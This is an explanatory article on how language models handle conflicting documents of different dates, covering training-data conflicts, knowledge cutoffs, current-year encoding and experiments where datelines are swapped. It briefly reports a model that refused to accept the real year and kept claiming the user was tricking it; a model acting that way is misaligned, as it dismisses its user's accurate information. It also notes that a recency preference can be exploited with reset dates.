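# Whether language models can use publication dates to decide which of two conflicting documents is more current

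## What a model needs in order to tell which document is newer

A language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents written over many years. Facts change in that time, so some of the documents conflict. For example, an old news story names one person as a country's president, and a newer story names someone else. Human readers usually settle such conflicts by checking the dates. Researchers have asked whether language models do the same, both with documents supplied alongside a question and with documents that appeared only in the training data.

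Tarvold Pumps is an invented company. Sixteen news articles from 2019 to 2022 name Joan Petrie as its chief executive, and one from March 2025 names Samir Haddad. No other documents about the company exist.

A careful reader concludes that Petrie ran the company at least from the first of the sixteen articles to the last, that Haddad was running it in March 2025, and that the handover fell somewhere in between. It matters little that sixteen articles name Petrie and only one names Haddad, since articles from 2022 and earlier are weak evidence about 2025. To reach this conclusion, the reader found out when each article appeared and put the dates in order. She knew that a company normally has one chief executive at a time (articles naming two different board members would not conflict). She checked that the 2025 article describes the present rather than the past, and she had some reason to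 think it reliable. She also kept a record of when Petrie was chief executive, because somebody may ask about 2020.

The problem with counting votes came up in database research well before it came up with language models. In *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava followed twelve web listings of Manhattan restaurants from January to March 2009 and found 280 restaurants that had recently closed. One listing, TasteSpace, still included 123 of them, although its entries were nearly always right when they were added. A source can be wrong from the start, right at first but never updated, or slow to update, and each case needs different treatment. Some listings also copied entries from others, including outdated ones. Sixteen articles about Petrie could likewise be sixteen independent observations, or one observation and fifteen copies.

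### In the prompt or in the weights

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. Pretraining is the long first stage, on a broad collection of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller set of texts, usually for a narrower purpose. It can adjust every weight or use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights fixed and train two thin matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

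The Tarvold articles can reach a model in two ways. In the first, all seventeen are in the prompt, the text the model receives along with the question. A user may have pasted them in, or a retrieval system may have inserted them from a document store. The model can then read the dates, provided the articles include them. In the second, the articles were in the training data, and the model must answer from its weights alone. It cannot reread a dateline, so a date can help only if training left some link between the date and the name. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) lists both kinds of conflict, along with a mixed kind in which the prompt contradicts the weights.

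When a model answers from its weights, its knowledge cutoff also matters. This is the date after which its training data contains no documents. A model with a cutoff of December 2023 cannot have learned about Haddad from the 2025 article, so Petrie is the best answer it could give. Nakshatri and colleagues allowed for this when they tested 12 models on cloud-computing announcements and reports of disease outbreaks. For each model, they discarded every document later than its cutoff before they determined the right answer. Accuracy was still 6 to 31% lower on facts that had changed than on facts without such conflicts, so an early cutoff cannot fully explain outdated answers.

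### Four kinds of time

"Newer" has at least four meanings here, and a document can easily be newer in one sense and older in another. Suppose two of the Tarvold articles have the following histories, and the handover took place in September 2023, a date none of the seventeen articles gives.

| | Article about Petrie | Article about Haddad |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | May 2020 | March 2025 |
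| Validity period of its statement | 2016 to September 2023 | September 2023 onwards |
| Date of collection from the web | August 2025 | June 2025 |
| Place in the training order | step 90,000 | step 20,000 |

A document's publication date is the date it was issued. A statement's validity period is the time during which it is true, and the document often doesn't specify that period. A company history from 2025 might mention that Petrie, as chief executive, opened a second factory in 2020. That history would be as recent as the article about Haddad, but it would give no reason to doubt what the article says about him. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) make the same point about their news collection in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. Only about 3.9% of its sentences explicitly mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018. For the rest, the publication date served as an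 approximate guide to the period a sentence was about.

Collection dates also mislead because developers gather training text from snapshots of the web, and a snapshot from 2023 holds many pages from 2019. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) took monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured which versions various models predicted best. The RedPajamas models predicted versions from 2019 best, even though their training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. The researchers searched the training collections and found that the web snapshots contained old copies and near-copies of Wikipedia text that the usual removal of duplicates had missed. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports an average gap of 2.71 years between the best-predicted version and the cutoff, across 13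 models. A late cutoff is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned mostly from late versions of a document.

Training order, the order in which a model is trained on texts, need not be chronological, because developers commonly shuffle the texts. It does leave a trace in the model, though. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on six sets of questions and answers in sequence. Each set dealt with different famous people, whose names the researchers had replaced with random strings so that knowledge from pretraining could not help. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. It distinguished people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people left out of the probe's training data. With low-rank adapters on a larger model, accuracy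 was about 85%.

The trace also persisted through further training. After thirty more passes through all six sets mixed together, the probe on the small model was still about 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Training again on an early set moved that set to the "recent" end of the scale. These models therefore contain something like a timestamp, but it records when the model trained on a text rather than when the text was published. Of the two articles in the table, it would presumably mark the one about Petrie as newer.

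### Changes and corrections

In the example so far, the 2025 article reports a change, in which Petrie had the job and Haddad later got it. The article could instead report a correction, explaining that the earlier stories all repeated one mistaken press listing, that Petrie was only ever the chair of the board, and that Haddad has run the company since 2018. In both versions, the answer to the undated question "Who is the chief executive of Tarvold Pumps?" is Haddad. The answer to the dated question "In 2020, who was the chief executive?" is Petrie if the article reports a change and Haddad if it reports a correction. An experiment that trained a model on these articles would have to include both questions, because the undated one cannot show whether the model has learned the right history.

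Logicians call it *update* when stored knowledge has to change because the world has changed, and *revision* when new information arrives about a world that has stayed the same (Katsuno and Mendelzon, *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, 1992). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* gives the example of a table that has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. Learning that there is a book on the table rules out the magazine, but learning that someone has since put a book there does not, because the magazine could already have been there.

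To distinguish a change in the world from a correction, Katsuno and Mendelzon store each statement with the time it is about. "Haddad is chief executive, 2025" does not contradict "Petrie is chief executive, 2020", so both can stay. A correction adds "Haddad is chief executive, 2020", and one of the two statements about 2020 has to go. Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, argues that the formal gap is narrower than the usual account suggests, since revision obeys much the same axioms as update, with a couple of them made stronger. That may well be right about the logic, but who was chief executive in 2020 still depends on whether the new statement is an update or a correction.

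Editors of Wikidata, the free database that many tests of changing facts draw on, follow a similar rule. Under Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*, they keep a value that used to be true and give it a start and an end date. They mark a value that was never correct as "deprecated", and ordinary queries then skip it.

Research on knowledge editing, which alters particular facts stored in a trained model without retraining it from scratch, has mostly dealt with facts that change over time. *PRISM Edit* (2026), for instance, requires an edited model to give the new answer for a date after the change, the old answer for a date before it, and the new answer when the question has no date. These requirements are sensible for a handover at Tarvold, but when an edit corrects an error, keeping the old answer for earlier dates would preserve the mistake.

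### The preference margin

Looking only at the name a model gives hides how close the other name came. A finer measure uses log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns. They are zero for a certainty and grow more negative as an answer becomes less likely. The preference margin is the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the old one:

$$m = \log P(\text{new} \mid \text{question}) - \log P(\text{old} \mid \text{question})$$

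Suppose a model gives Haddad a probability of 0.02 and Petrie 0.32 after the words "The chief executive of Tarvold Pumps is". The logarithms are −3.91 and −1.14, so the margin, Haddad's minus Petrie's, is −2.77. It is negative because Petrie, the old name, is more probable. If adding "As of March 2025," to the front raises Haddad to 0.24 and lowers Petrie to 0.12, the margin becomes +0.69. A rise to only −0.5 would leave Petrie as the answer but would still be evidence that the date had some effect.

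Names split into different numbers of tokens, and a longer name tends to get a lower probability because the probabilities of its tokens are multiplied together. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the average log-probability per token. Averaging changes the size of the margin between two names and occasionally its sign, so margins based on averages are not interchangeable with margins based on totals.

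### What training rewards

In training, the model receives a text and has to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, adds up the negative log-probabilities of the tokens that actually came next:

$$L = -\sum_t \log q(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Here $z_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $q$ is the model's probability for it. The formula has no term for when the text was written or whether it is still true. An article from 2020 contributes to the loss in the same way as one from 2025, and to predict the 2020 article well, the model has to assign high probability to Petrie's name where it appears.

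*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) shows that the loss reaches its lower bound when the model's probabilities after each context match the frequencies in the training data. Suppose all seventeen Tarvold articles contain the same sentence opening, followed by Petrie in sixteen and Haddad in one. The probabilities that minimize the loss are then 16/17 for Petrie and 1/17 for Haddad. The margin is ln(1/16), again −2.77, and the average loss on the name is about 0.22. For a question about the present, a careful reader might prefer a model that gave Haddad 0.9 and Petrie 0.1, but that model's average loss would be about 2.17, and further training on the same articles would push it back towards Petrie.

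Thrampoulidis's mathematics covers linear models with fixed representations of the context, and real articles do not all use the same sentence. More importantly, a real article may print its date before the name. The contexts then differ, and the loss rewards linking 2020 with Petrie and 2025 with Haddad. Training with date prefixes tries to make such links more common. But these links help only with questions that mention a date. For an undated question, the model has to rely on something else, and the loss does not train it to prefer the latest date.

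Besides frequency, a model can fall back on how a text is written. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that pretrained models learn faster from formal texts and from texts with fewer spelling mistakes, and favour their content when sources conflict. They attribute this preference to the tendency of texts with these features to agree with the majority of the data. A well-edited article about Haddad might benefit a little from this preference, but so would sixteen well-edited articles about Petrie.

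Dhingra and colleagues use the term *averaging* for what happens when a model learns from conflicting texts without their dates. In their example, some texts place the basketball player LeBron James with the Cavaliers and others with the Lakers. The model may end up with low confidence in each of the correct answers. In the Tarvold case the ratio is sixteen to one, so the model would probably give a confident but outdated answer. If the company had gone through four chief executives with equal coverage, the model would give each about a quarter of the probability.

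Dhingra and colleagues looked for this averaging in T5, a Google model that fills in blanks in a text, after further training on news from 2010 to 2018. They trained one version on all the years shuffled together, without dates, and others on a single year each. The undated version did better on facts that had stayed true for a long time and worse on facts that had held for less than five years, where averaging should cause the most errors. Its wrong answers included both past and future officeholders. It named Janet Yellen as chair of the US Federal Reserve in 2019, after she had left, and Theresa May as head of the British government in 2011, five years before she took office. The researchers chose these examples from questions that a version trained with dates had answered correctly, so the examples illustrate the kind of error but don't show how common it is.

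## Recognising when a text was written and what year it is now

A model can read an article's date if it is printed in the text, as when the article about Samir Haddad has "March 2025" under its headline. If no date is printed, the model has to infer it from other details in the text, such as who holds which office, which events have already happened and what people call things.

Printed dates are more exact, but many texts have none. In *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026) found that 2.5% of the documents they took from a 2018 Wikipedia snapshot mentioned that year. The equivalent shares were 1.9% for a 2021 snapshot and 1.1% for a 2023 snapshot. A year printed in a text may also not be the year it was written. The 2025 company history of Tarvold Pumps mentions 2020 only because Joan Petrie opened a factory that year.

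### Dating a text from its words

Computer scientists could roughly date texts from vocabulary alone well before large language models. Kumar, Lease and colleagues (2012), in *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues*, deleted every date and number from a training set of 224,476 Wikipedia biographies. They divided history into spans of equal length and counted which words appeared in the biographies of people alive in each span. For a new document $d$, the probability of span $x$ is then

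$$P(x \mid d) \propto P(x) \prod_{w \in d} P(w \mid x)$$

Here $P(w \mid x)$ is the frequency of word $w$ in the biographies for span $x$, blended with its frequency in the whole collection so that a word missing from those biographies does not rule the span out. $P(x)$ is the share of biographies that belong to the span. Each word in the document adjusts the probabilities. For example, "telegraph" would raise the probability of nineteenth-century spans and lower that of medieval ones. The estimate is the midpoint of the most probable span. On short stories from 1798 to 2008, the median error was 17 years.

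All the biographies came from a 2010 copy of Wikipedia, so their word counts reflect the period a text is about more than when it was written. A modern biography of Walter Raleigh, for example, describes Elizabethan events in recent prose. Short stories are usually set close to the time they were written, which is presumably why the method worked on them. The Tarvold company history was written five years after the period it covers, so a method like this could easily mistake it for a document from 2020.

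Newer classifiers also work on a coarse scale. *Chronologic* (2026) fine-tunes the language model DeBERTa-v3-large to sort passages into ten-year bins from 1680 to 2040. It then compares the error on each passage with the errors on genuine prose from the same period, instead of relying on the predicted date alone.

Other researchers have looked for dates in embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent texts, in which similar texts get similar numbers. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) did this without any training. They picked a few pairs of texts, one early and one late, subtracted the early text's embedding from the late one's, and added up the differences. The sum is a direction from early to late, and they ranked all the texts by how closely their embeddings pointed that way.

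The embedding model voyage-lite-01 produced a ranking that had a Kendall correlation of 0.79 with the true order, with three pairs of State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019. Kendall's measure is the share of text pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0.79 means about 90% of pairs were in the right order. OpenAI's older ada-002 reached 0.59, or about 80% of pairs in the right order. The best result, 0.87, came from voyage-lite-01 on speeches by Republican presidents only.

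These speeches name years, events and people, so some of the ranking may come from printed dates. When Feuerstein and colleagues masked such references, a signal remained, but they describe this check as preliminary. They also tried the method on one newspaper's world news from May 2020 to October 2025, using one averaged embedding per day. It ordered days well between the example dates but failed on days beyond them. The direction seems to follow the topics of a particular period rather than time in general. This is a real weakness for judging which document is more current, because the newest document in a conflict is often newer than any example.

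Kim and colleagues trained a model to predict a document's date. They started from Contriever, a retriever, which finds documents by comparing their embeddings with that of a question. They trained one copy to favour documents from the December 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia and another to favour those from December 2021, then blended the two sets of weights in different proportions to get copies for the time between. A simple classifier used a document's embeddings from ten such copies to predict its date.

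| Embeddings given to the classifier | Right year, out of 4 | Right month, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 8.3% |
| Ordinary Contriever | 50.2% | 22.2% |
| Ten time-tuned copies | 76.6% | 27.4% |

Few of the documents name the snapshot year, so most of this accuracy must come from other content. However, Kim and colleagues built their training documents from dated snapshots, and a snapshot's date is when the text was collected. They dropped articles that had not changed between snapshots, but kept all the old sentences in any article that had gained a new one. The predictor's success is therefore better evidence that embeddings distinguish versions of Wikipedia than that they reveal when each passage was written.

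Two long news articles published five years apart probably contain enough information for a model to put them in order without datelines. A two-line company notice contains much less evidence of when it was written.

### Why the present matters

Publication dates are enough to put the Tarvold articles in order, but answering "Who is the chief executive?" also requires knowing how much time has passed since the last article. An article from March 2025 is nearly conclusive evidence in April 2025 but would be weak evidence in 2035, when a careful reader would say that Haddad had the job ten years ago.

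A model that has the wrong current year can also treat a reliable document as suspect. If it treats 2023 as the current year, an article from March 2025 appears to come from the future. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* cites a November 2025 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about a model that denied the year was 2025 and kept producing reasons why he must be tricking it.

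### The stated year and the tense-implied year

The Stanford current-year study measured in two ways which year a model treats as the present. For the stated year, it averaged the years in the model's responses to ten prompts that called for the current year, such as a request for a story that begins with that year.

The prompts used to find the tense-implied year never mentioned the present. The model received the words "In 1960 there" and assigned probabilities to the next word. "Was" and "were" imply that 1960 is past, while "is", "are" and "will" imply that it is present or future. The test was repeated for successive years. The tense-implied year is the first for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms.

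In 13 base models, which have had only pretraining, the year implied by verb tense differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average and by two years at most. With a month added to the prompt, the average error fell to 0.75 years, although one model, OLMo2-7B, was off by five years. The shift from past to present tense also appeared in sentences that put the verb before the year, such as "The party was fun in 2019".

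Word statistics explain much of this accuracy. The OLMo2 models, whose training data is public, were trained first on a broad web collection and then on a smaller, better-quality one. The year implied by their choice of tense moved from 2021 after the first stage to 2023 after the second in the smaller model, and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger. The researchers counted how often each verb followed "In [year] there" in samples of the data. The counts alone implied 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. A model trained to predict the next word would probably learn a pattern like this whether or not it had any wider notion of the present.

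The stated year has a different origin. After pretraining, the smaller OLMo2 model gave an average of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts. After fine-tuning on example instructions and answers, it gave 2023 for every prompt, which was also the most common year in the fine-tuning data. To test whether this was a coincidence, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning without any example that contained a number of 1000 or more. The model then consistently gave 2021. When they raised or lowered every four-digit number in the data by a fixed amount, the stated year moved by almost exactly that amount.

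The two years also seem to depend on different parts of the network. In OLMo2-7B, the researchers found a single direction in the activations at the year's last token that controlled the verb's tense. Replacing the component along that direction with the one from a prompt about another year usually changed the tense to match. They found no common mechanism for the stated year, and the parts that mattered varied with the wording of the question.

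### Changing the current year

Developers often put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a user's message. The current-year study tested this with the sentence "The current year is" followed by each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. After the researchers fine-tuned one small model, OLMo2-1B, with a dated system prompt, the year it stated matched the prompt 94.6% of the time, while the year implied by its verb tenses matched 1.7% of the time. Without dated prompts in its fine-tuning, the same model scored 50.7% and 1.4%. In both versions, the year implied by its verb tenses stayed between 2019 and 2030.

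Other models varied a good deal. The table gives results for some of them, including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models.

| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Tense-implied year matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

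The gap is therefore common, but 1.7% is not typical, and in Gemma3-4B the tense-implied year moved more often. The largest model in the study has 27 billion parameters, so the results do not show how the leading systems of 2026 behave.

Fine-tuning worked better than prompting, but it reliably changed only the stated year, not the year implied by the model's use of tense. The experiment used eight versions of OLMo2-1B fine-tuned on data with shifted years, with target years from 1988 to 2223. The stated year was always within one year of the target. The tense-implied year matched the target exactly only for 2029, and came within three years for 2017 and 2041. It stayed at 2020 when the target was 1988, and at 2022 when the target was 2223.

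They then tried knowledge editing. They first used ROME, a method for changing single facts, to edit the stated year. The stated year then matched all eight targets, but the tense-implied year stayed between 2020 and 2023. They also used a related method, MEMIT, to edit many links between years and verbs at once. This brought the tense-implied year within six years of every target, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

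Verb choice is limited evidence of how well a model reasons about dates. A model could strongly tend to write "was" after "In 1990 there" and still reason correctly from a date in its prompt when the question calls for it. The study does show that a model that names the right year may not treat other years accordingly. A separate test is needed to find out whether today's date helps a model choose between two conflicting documents.

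### Several cutoffs in one model

The training cutoff is a natural choice for the date a model treats as the present, but a single date makes the cutoff seem more definite than it is. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help write 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, and checked them by hand. They kept only questions that nobody could have reliably answered before the event. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. They then used a statistical method to look for dates at which the average score changed abruptly.

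The average score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dropped twice, from 1.25 for events up to February 2023 to 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and to 0.05 for later events. Over the same periods, the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 29% to 47% and then 95%. Anthropic gives January 2025 as the cutoff, which fits the second drop, but a user relying on that date would not know about the first. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model on data up to early 2023 and then updated it more selectively.

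That explanation is plausible, but in their results at least eleven models from nine developers have their first break on 19 or 26 February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have finished a training stage in the same week. The shared break could also come from harder questions from that date on, or from a change in the web text that all of them collected. Neither fully explains the results, since Grok-3 and GPT-4o show no break there.

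A model's answer about its own cutoff can be wrong, so the cutoff needs to be measured. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, but its scores dropped in September 2023, and Pęzik and colleagues list OpenAI's stated cutoff as July 2024. xAI's Grok-4 gave a date in late 2023, about a year before its scores fell.

A model's cutoff can also depend on the subject. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) searched OLMo-2's training data for statements and minutes of the committee that sets US interest rates. Those texts stop on 2 November 2022, a year before the cutoff the developers give for the whole model.

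Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, found a larger gap with 2,226 dated facts about US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff of Llama-3.3-70B, yet the model's accuracy fell to the level of guessing on facts dated after mid-2021. On the news questions of Pęzik and colleagues, the same model's scores dropped in February and September 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may also extend a few months past its stated cutoff.

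A model that answers from its weights therefore has no single "last known" date for everything it has learned. Its newest information about Tarvold Pumps might be years older than its newest information about an election.

### Holding date information and using it

All these tests check a model's answers, probabilities or embeddings for information about time. None of them tests which of two conflicting documents the model follows. This matters because a model can contain information that has little effect on a given answer.

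A classifier could identify the right year from Contriever's embeddings half the time, twice as often as by guessing. If Contriever used that information well, naming a year in the question should help it find documents from that year. Kim and colleagues scored its five top-ranked documents on a scale from 0 to 100. For questions about 2018, the score was 29.9 when the question left the year implicit and 29.3 when it named the year. Naming the year made just as little difference for 2019 and 2020. It helped noticeably only for 2021, when the score rose from 33.1 to 37.9. Feuerstein and colleagues' method likewise doesn't need an embedding model that ranks texts by date, because the researchers chose early and late examples that showed the method where to look.

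The current-year study found a similar case with facts when it prompted the two OLMo2 models for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent host of the Winter Olympics. The base versions' verb tenses implied current years of 2023 and 2024, but they gave an up-to-date answer to only 4% of the prompts and a real but older answer to 81%. After instruction fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the time, and the share of up-to-date answers rose to 25%. The models may never have learned some of the newer facts well enough to recall them. Even so, using verb tenses that fit 2023 clearly did not mean that a model would give the facts of 2023.

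A date can also affect a response in the wrong way, by changing how the model describes its answers but having almost no effect on which answers it chooses. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to pick the right value for each fact and mark each answer as known or predicted. When they added an instruction to answer as of the month before the outcome, the share of answers marked as known fell from 39% to 1%, while accuracy went from 76% to 75%. For example, when told that it was 31 December 2020, GPT-5 marked Intel's closing share price for January 2021 as a prediction but chose the correct figure, $55.51.

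Dates can also change answers to which they are irrelevant. Many models come with a template that inserts today's date before the user's message. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, varied that date between 2024 and 2026 on tests of mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following instructions. In a typical case, 6.6% of the items switched, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

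One test is to swap the datelines on the Petrie and Haddad articles, leave the rest of the text unchanged, and see whether the model's answer changes. Some answers would change simply because the prompt had changed, so a different answer doesn't by itself show that the model used the dates. If the model does use them, its answers should switch to the article that now has the later date much more often than they switch to the other one.

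## Choosing between dated documents in a prompt

In *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning*, Chiang and Lee (2024) ran an early controlled test of what happens when two conflicting documents swap dates. They had GPT-4 write 125 yes-or-no questions about things that do not exist, so no model could have learned the answers in training. One question was whether the "PantheraX genome project" had edited leopards' genes to prevent a disease. For each question, GPT-4 also wrote one web page supporting "yes" and one supporting "no".

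Chiang and Lee put a publication date under each title, 1 April 2020 on one page and 1 April 2024 on the other, and then swapped the dates. They showed every pair of pages in both orders, because some models favour whichever page comes first or last. An answer that changed with the order did not count as a "no". They ran the date test on eight of the paper's ten models. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered "no" when it had to reply in one word.

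| Model | "No" page newer | "Yes" page newer | "No" page newer, today's date given | "Yes" page newer, today's date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 76.0% | 42.4% | 92.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 84.0% | 73.6% | 99.2% | 26.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 96.8% | 98.4% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 96.8% | 84.8% | 99.2% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89.6% | 76.0% | 99.2% | 32.8% |
| Tulu-2-7B | 48.0% | 44.8% | 55.2% | 43.2% |
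| Llama-2-13B | 99.2% | 99.2% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without today's date in the prompt, GPT-4-turbo's share of "no" answers fell from 76.0% to 42.4% when the later date moved to the "yes" page. Chiang and Lee also report a flip ratio, the share of questions on which swapping the dates changed the answer at all, which was 47.2% for GPT-4-turbo. The flip ratio can mislead on its own, because Tulu-2-7B had a higher one, 50.4%, but its share of "no" answers fell by only 3.2 points, so its changes did not consistently follow the later date.

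Llama-2-7B never answered "no" to both orders of the same two pages, so its share was zero in all four conditions. A strong bias towards "yes" could have hidden an effect of the dates. A second version of the test, in which the models explained their answers, provides some sign of this. In that version, with today's date in the prompt, Llama-2-7B's share of "no" answers fell from 76.0% to 64.8% after the swap.

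### What today's date adds

The last two columns of the table show the effect of adding the sentence "Today is 2024/04/30." GPT-4-turbo's flip ratio rose from 47.2% to 77.6%. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the swap moved the share of "no" answers by 72.8 points with the sentence and 10.4 points without it.

It is not certain why the sentence helped so much. The later date, 1 April 2024, fell after the knowledge cutoff of every model tested, so without the sentence a model might have used an earlier year as the current one and treated the newer page as a document from the future. The sentence may also have drawn attention to the dates. Chiang and Lee used only one value for today's date, so their results cannot separate these explanations. Setting it to 2022, for example, would have put the newer page's date in the future and shown whether this affected the models' choices.

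The written explanations suggest that several models used the dates deliberately. Up to 93.6% of GPT-4-turbo's responses and at least 32.8% of Llama-3-8B's mentioned 2020 or 2024. A common justification was that the answer came from the more up-to-date source.

The effect was weaker on 355 real controversies, tested with real web pages. With today's date in the prompt, the swap lowered GPT-4-turbo's share of "no" answers only from 52.4% to 39.4%. Chiang and Lee suggest the models already leaned towards an answer on these questions. The pages also contained real arguments, which a reader may reasonably weigh more heavily than a date.

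Chiang and Lee repeated the experiment with sources instead of dates, labelling one page as coming from Wikipedia and the other from the blogging site WordPress. GPT-4-turbo answered "no" 83.2% of the time when the "no" page had the Wikipedia address and 74.4% when it had the WordPress one. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 73.6% and 82.4%. When the models explained their answers, swapping the sources had no significant effect on any model. Yet the models said Wikipedia was more trustworthy when asked directly. These models made little use of source labels in the prompt, though training may be able to teach a model to rely on them.

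### When the newer document deserves preference

A later date is a good reason to believe the article about Samir Haddad over the ones about Joan Petrie, because companies change their chief executives. The date is less clearly a good reason in Chiang and Lee's test, where one question asks whether a dental implant called the DentaHeal 400 regenerates tooth enamel. An implant's abilities don't change the way a company's chief executive does. The later page might correct a mistake in the earlier one, or it might just be a later advertisement. Chiang and Lee therefore leave open whether a preference for newer pages is desirable.

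A rough calculation shows how much a date ought to matter. Suppose facts of a certain kind last $T$ years on average and are equally likely to change at any moment. The probability that a statement is still true $t$ years after publication is then

$$P(\text{still true}) = e^{-t/T}$$

If chief executives stay for seven years on average, an article from May 2020 has about a 50% chance of naming the right person in April 2025. An article from March 2025 has about a 99% chance. A person's place of birth never changes, so both probabilities are 100%. If two articles disagree about a birthplace, one of them must be wrong, but their dates alone don't show which.

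The right document also depends on the period the question asks about. A model that always chose the latest document would name Haddad even when asked who ran the company in 2020, before the handover.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, looked for a preference that does not depend on such differences. They studied reranking, in which a model sorts search results by relevance to the query. They added false dates to passages from a standard test collection.

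In one experiment, language models chose the more relevant of two passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1 January 1980 and the other 1 January 2025, and asked again. Llama-3-8B reversed 25.2% of its choices, Llama-3-70B 21.0%, Qwen2.5-7B 12.1% and Qwen2.5-72B 8.9%.

These percentages probably overstate the preference for recent dates. Only the passage the model had already chosen received the old date, so any change in the model's choice counts as a reversal in favour of the newer passage, even if merely adding text caused it. Chiang and Lee's design avoids this problem by giving each page each date in turn.

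The other experiment tested seven models on lists of 100 passages. After a model had sorted a list, Fang and colleagues dated the last passage 2025 and each passage above it one year earlier than the one below, so the top passage was dated 1926. The model then sorted the list again. The average date of the top ten passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years more recent, with the smallest shift for Qwen2.5-72B and the largest for Llama-3-8B.

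Each place in the list was worth one year, so a shift of 4.8 years means that the new top ten had previously ranked 4.8 places lower on average. A complete reversal would have produced a shift of 90 years. The top ten also started with the ten oldest dates, so any change in which passages it contained would have raised its average year. The second ten is a fairer test, since passages could enter it from above or below. Its average year rose by 0.2 to 1.0 years for all seven models on both sets of queries. The models seem to favour recent dates, but in most cases the effect on the ranking was small.

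Fang and colleagues call the preference a bias because the dates added no information about the content. However, for a query about current tax rates, a person would also rate a passage from 1926 lower. The term "bias" fits only queries for which age is irrelevant, and the researchers did not analyse those separately.

A preference for later dates is also easy to exploit. Fang and colleagues point out that a website owner can fix a typo and reset the "last updated" date without changing anything of substance. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) describes a test that takes old documents, keeps their main claims, and gives them invented web addresses and new dates, usually later than that of the document with the right answer. In the Tarvold Pumps example, this would be like reposting a 2020 article about Petrie in 2026. A model that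 looked only at the date at the top would go back to naming Petrie.

### An outdated passage beside a current one

When a fact has really changed, the newer passage is right, so errors are easier to count. In *HOH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June 2024 onwards to find sentences whose facts had changed, such as the team of the basketball player Russell Westbrook, who moved from the Los Angeles Clippers to the Denver Nuggets. A language model turned each change into a question with a current and an outdated answer. The researchers used 10,000 of the resulting 96,124 questions to test models.

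The prompts included today's date, the date each passage was last modified, and an instruction to prioritize the most current information. The table shows the share of correct answers when the current passage appeared with either an outdated version of it or a passage on a similar subject that did not contain the answer.

| Model | With a related passage | With an outdated passage |
|---|---|---|
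| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.2% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.8% | 55.6% |

Some of the lost correct answers became "I don't know", but wrong answers also rose, from 4.1% to 10.1% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 3.5% to 21.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Prompt length cannot explain the drop in accuracy, because both prompts held two passages. Even six related passages beside the current one barely affected Llama-3.1-70B, which still answered 92.6% of the questions correctly.

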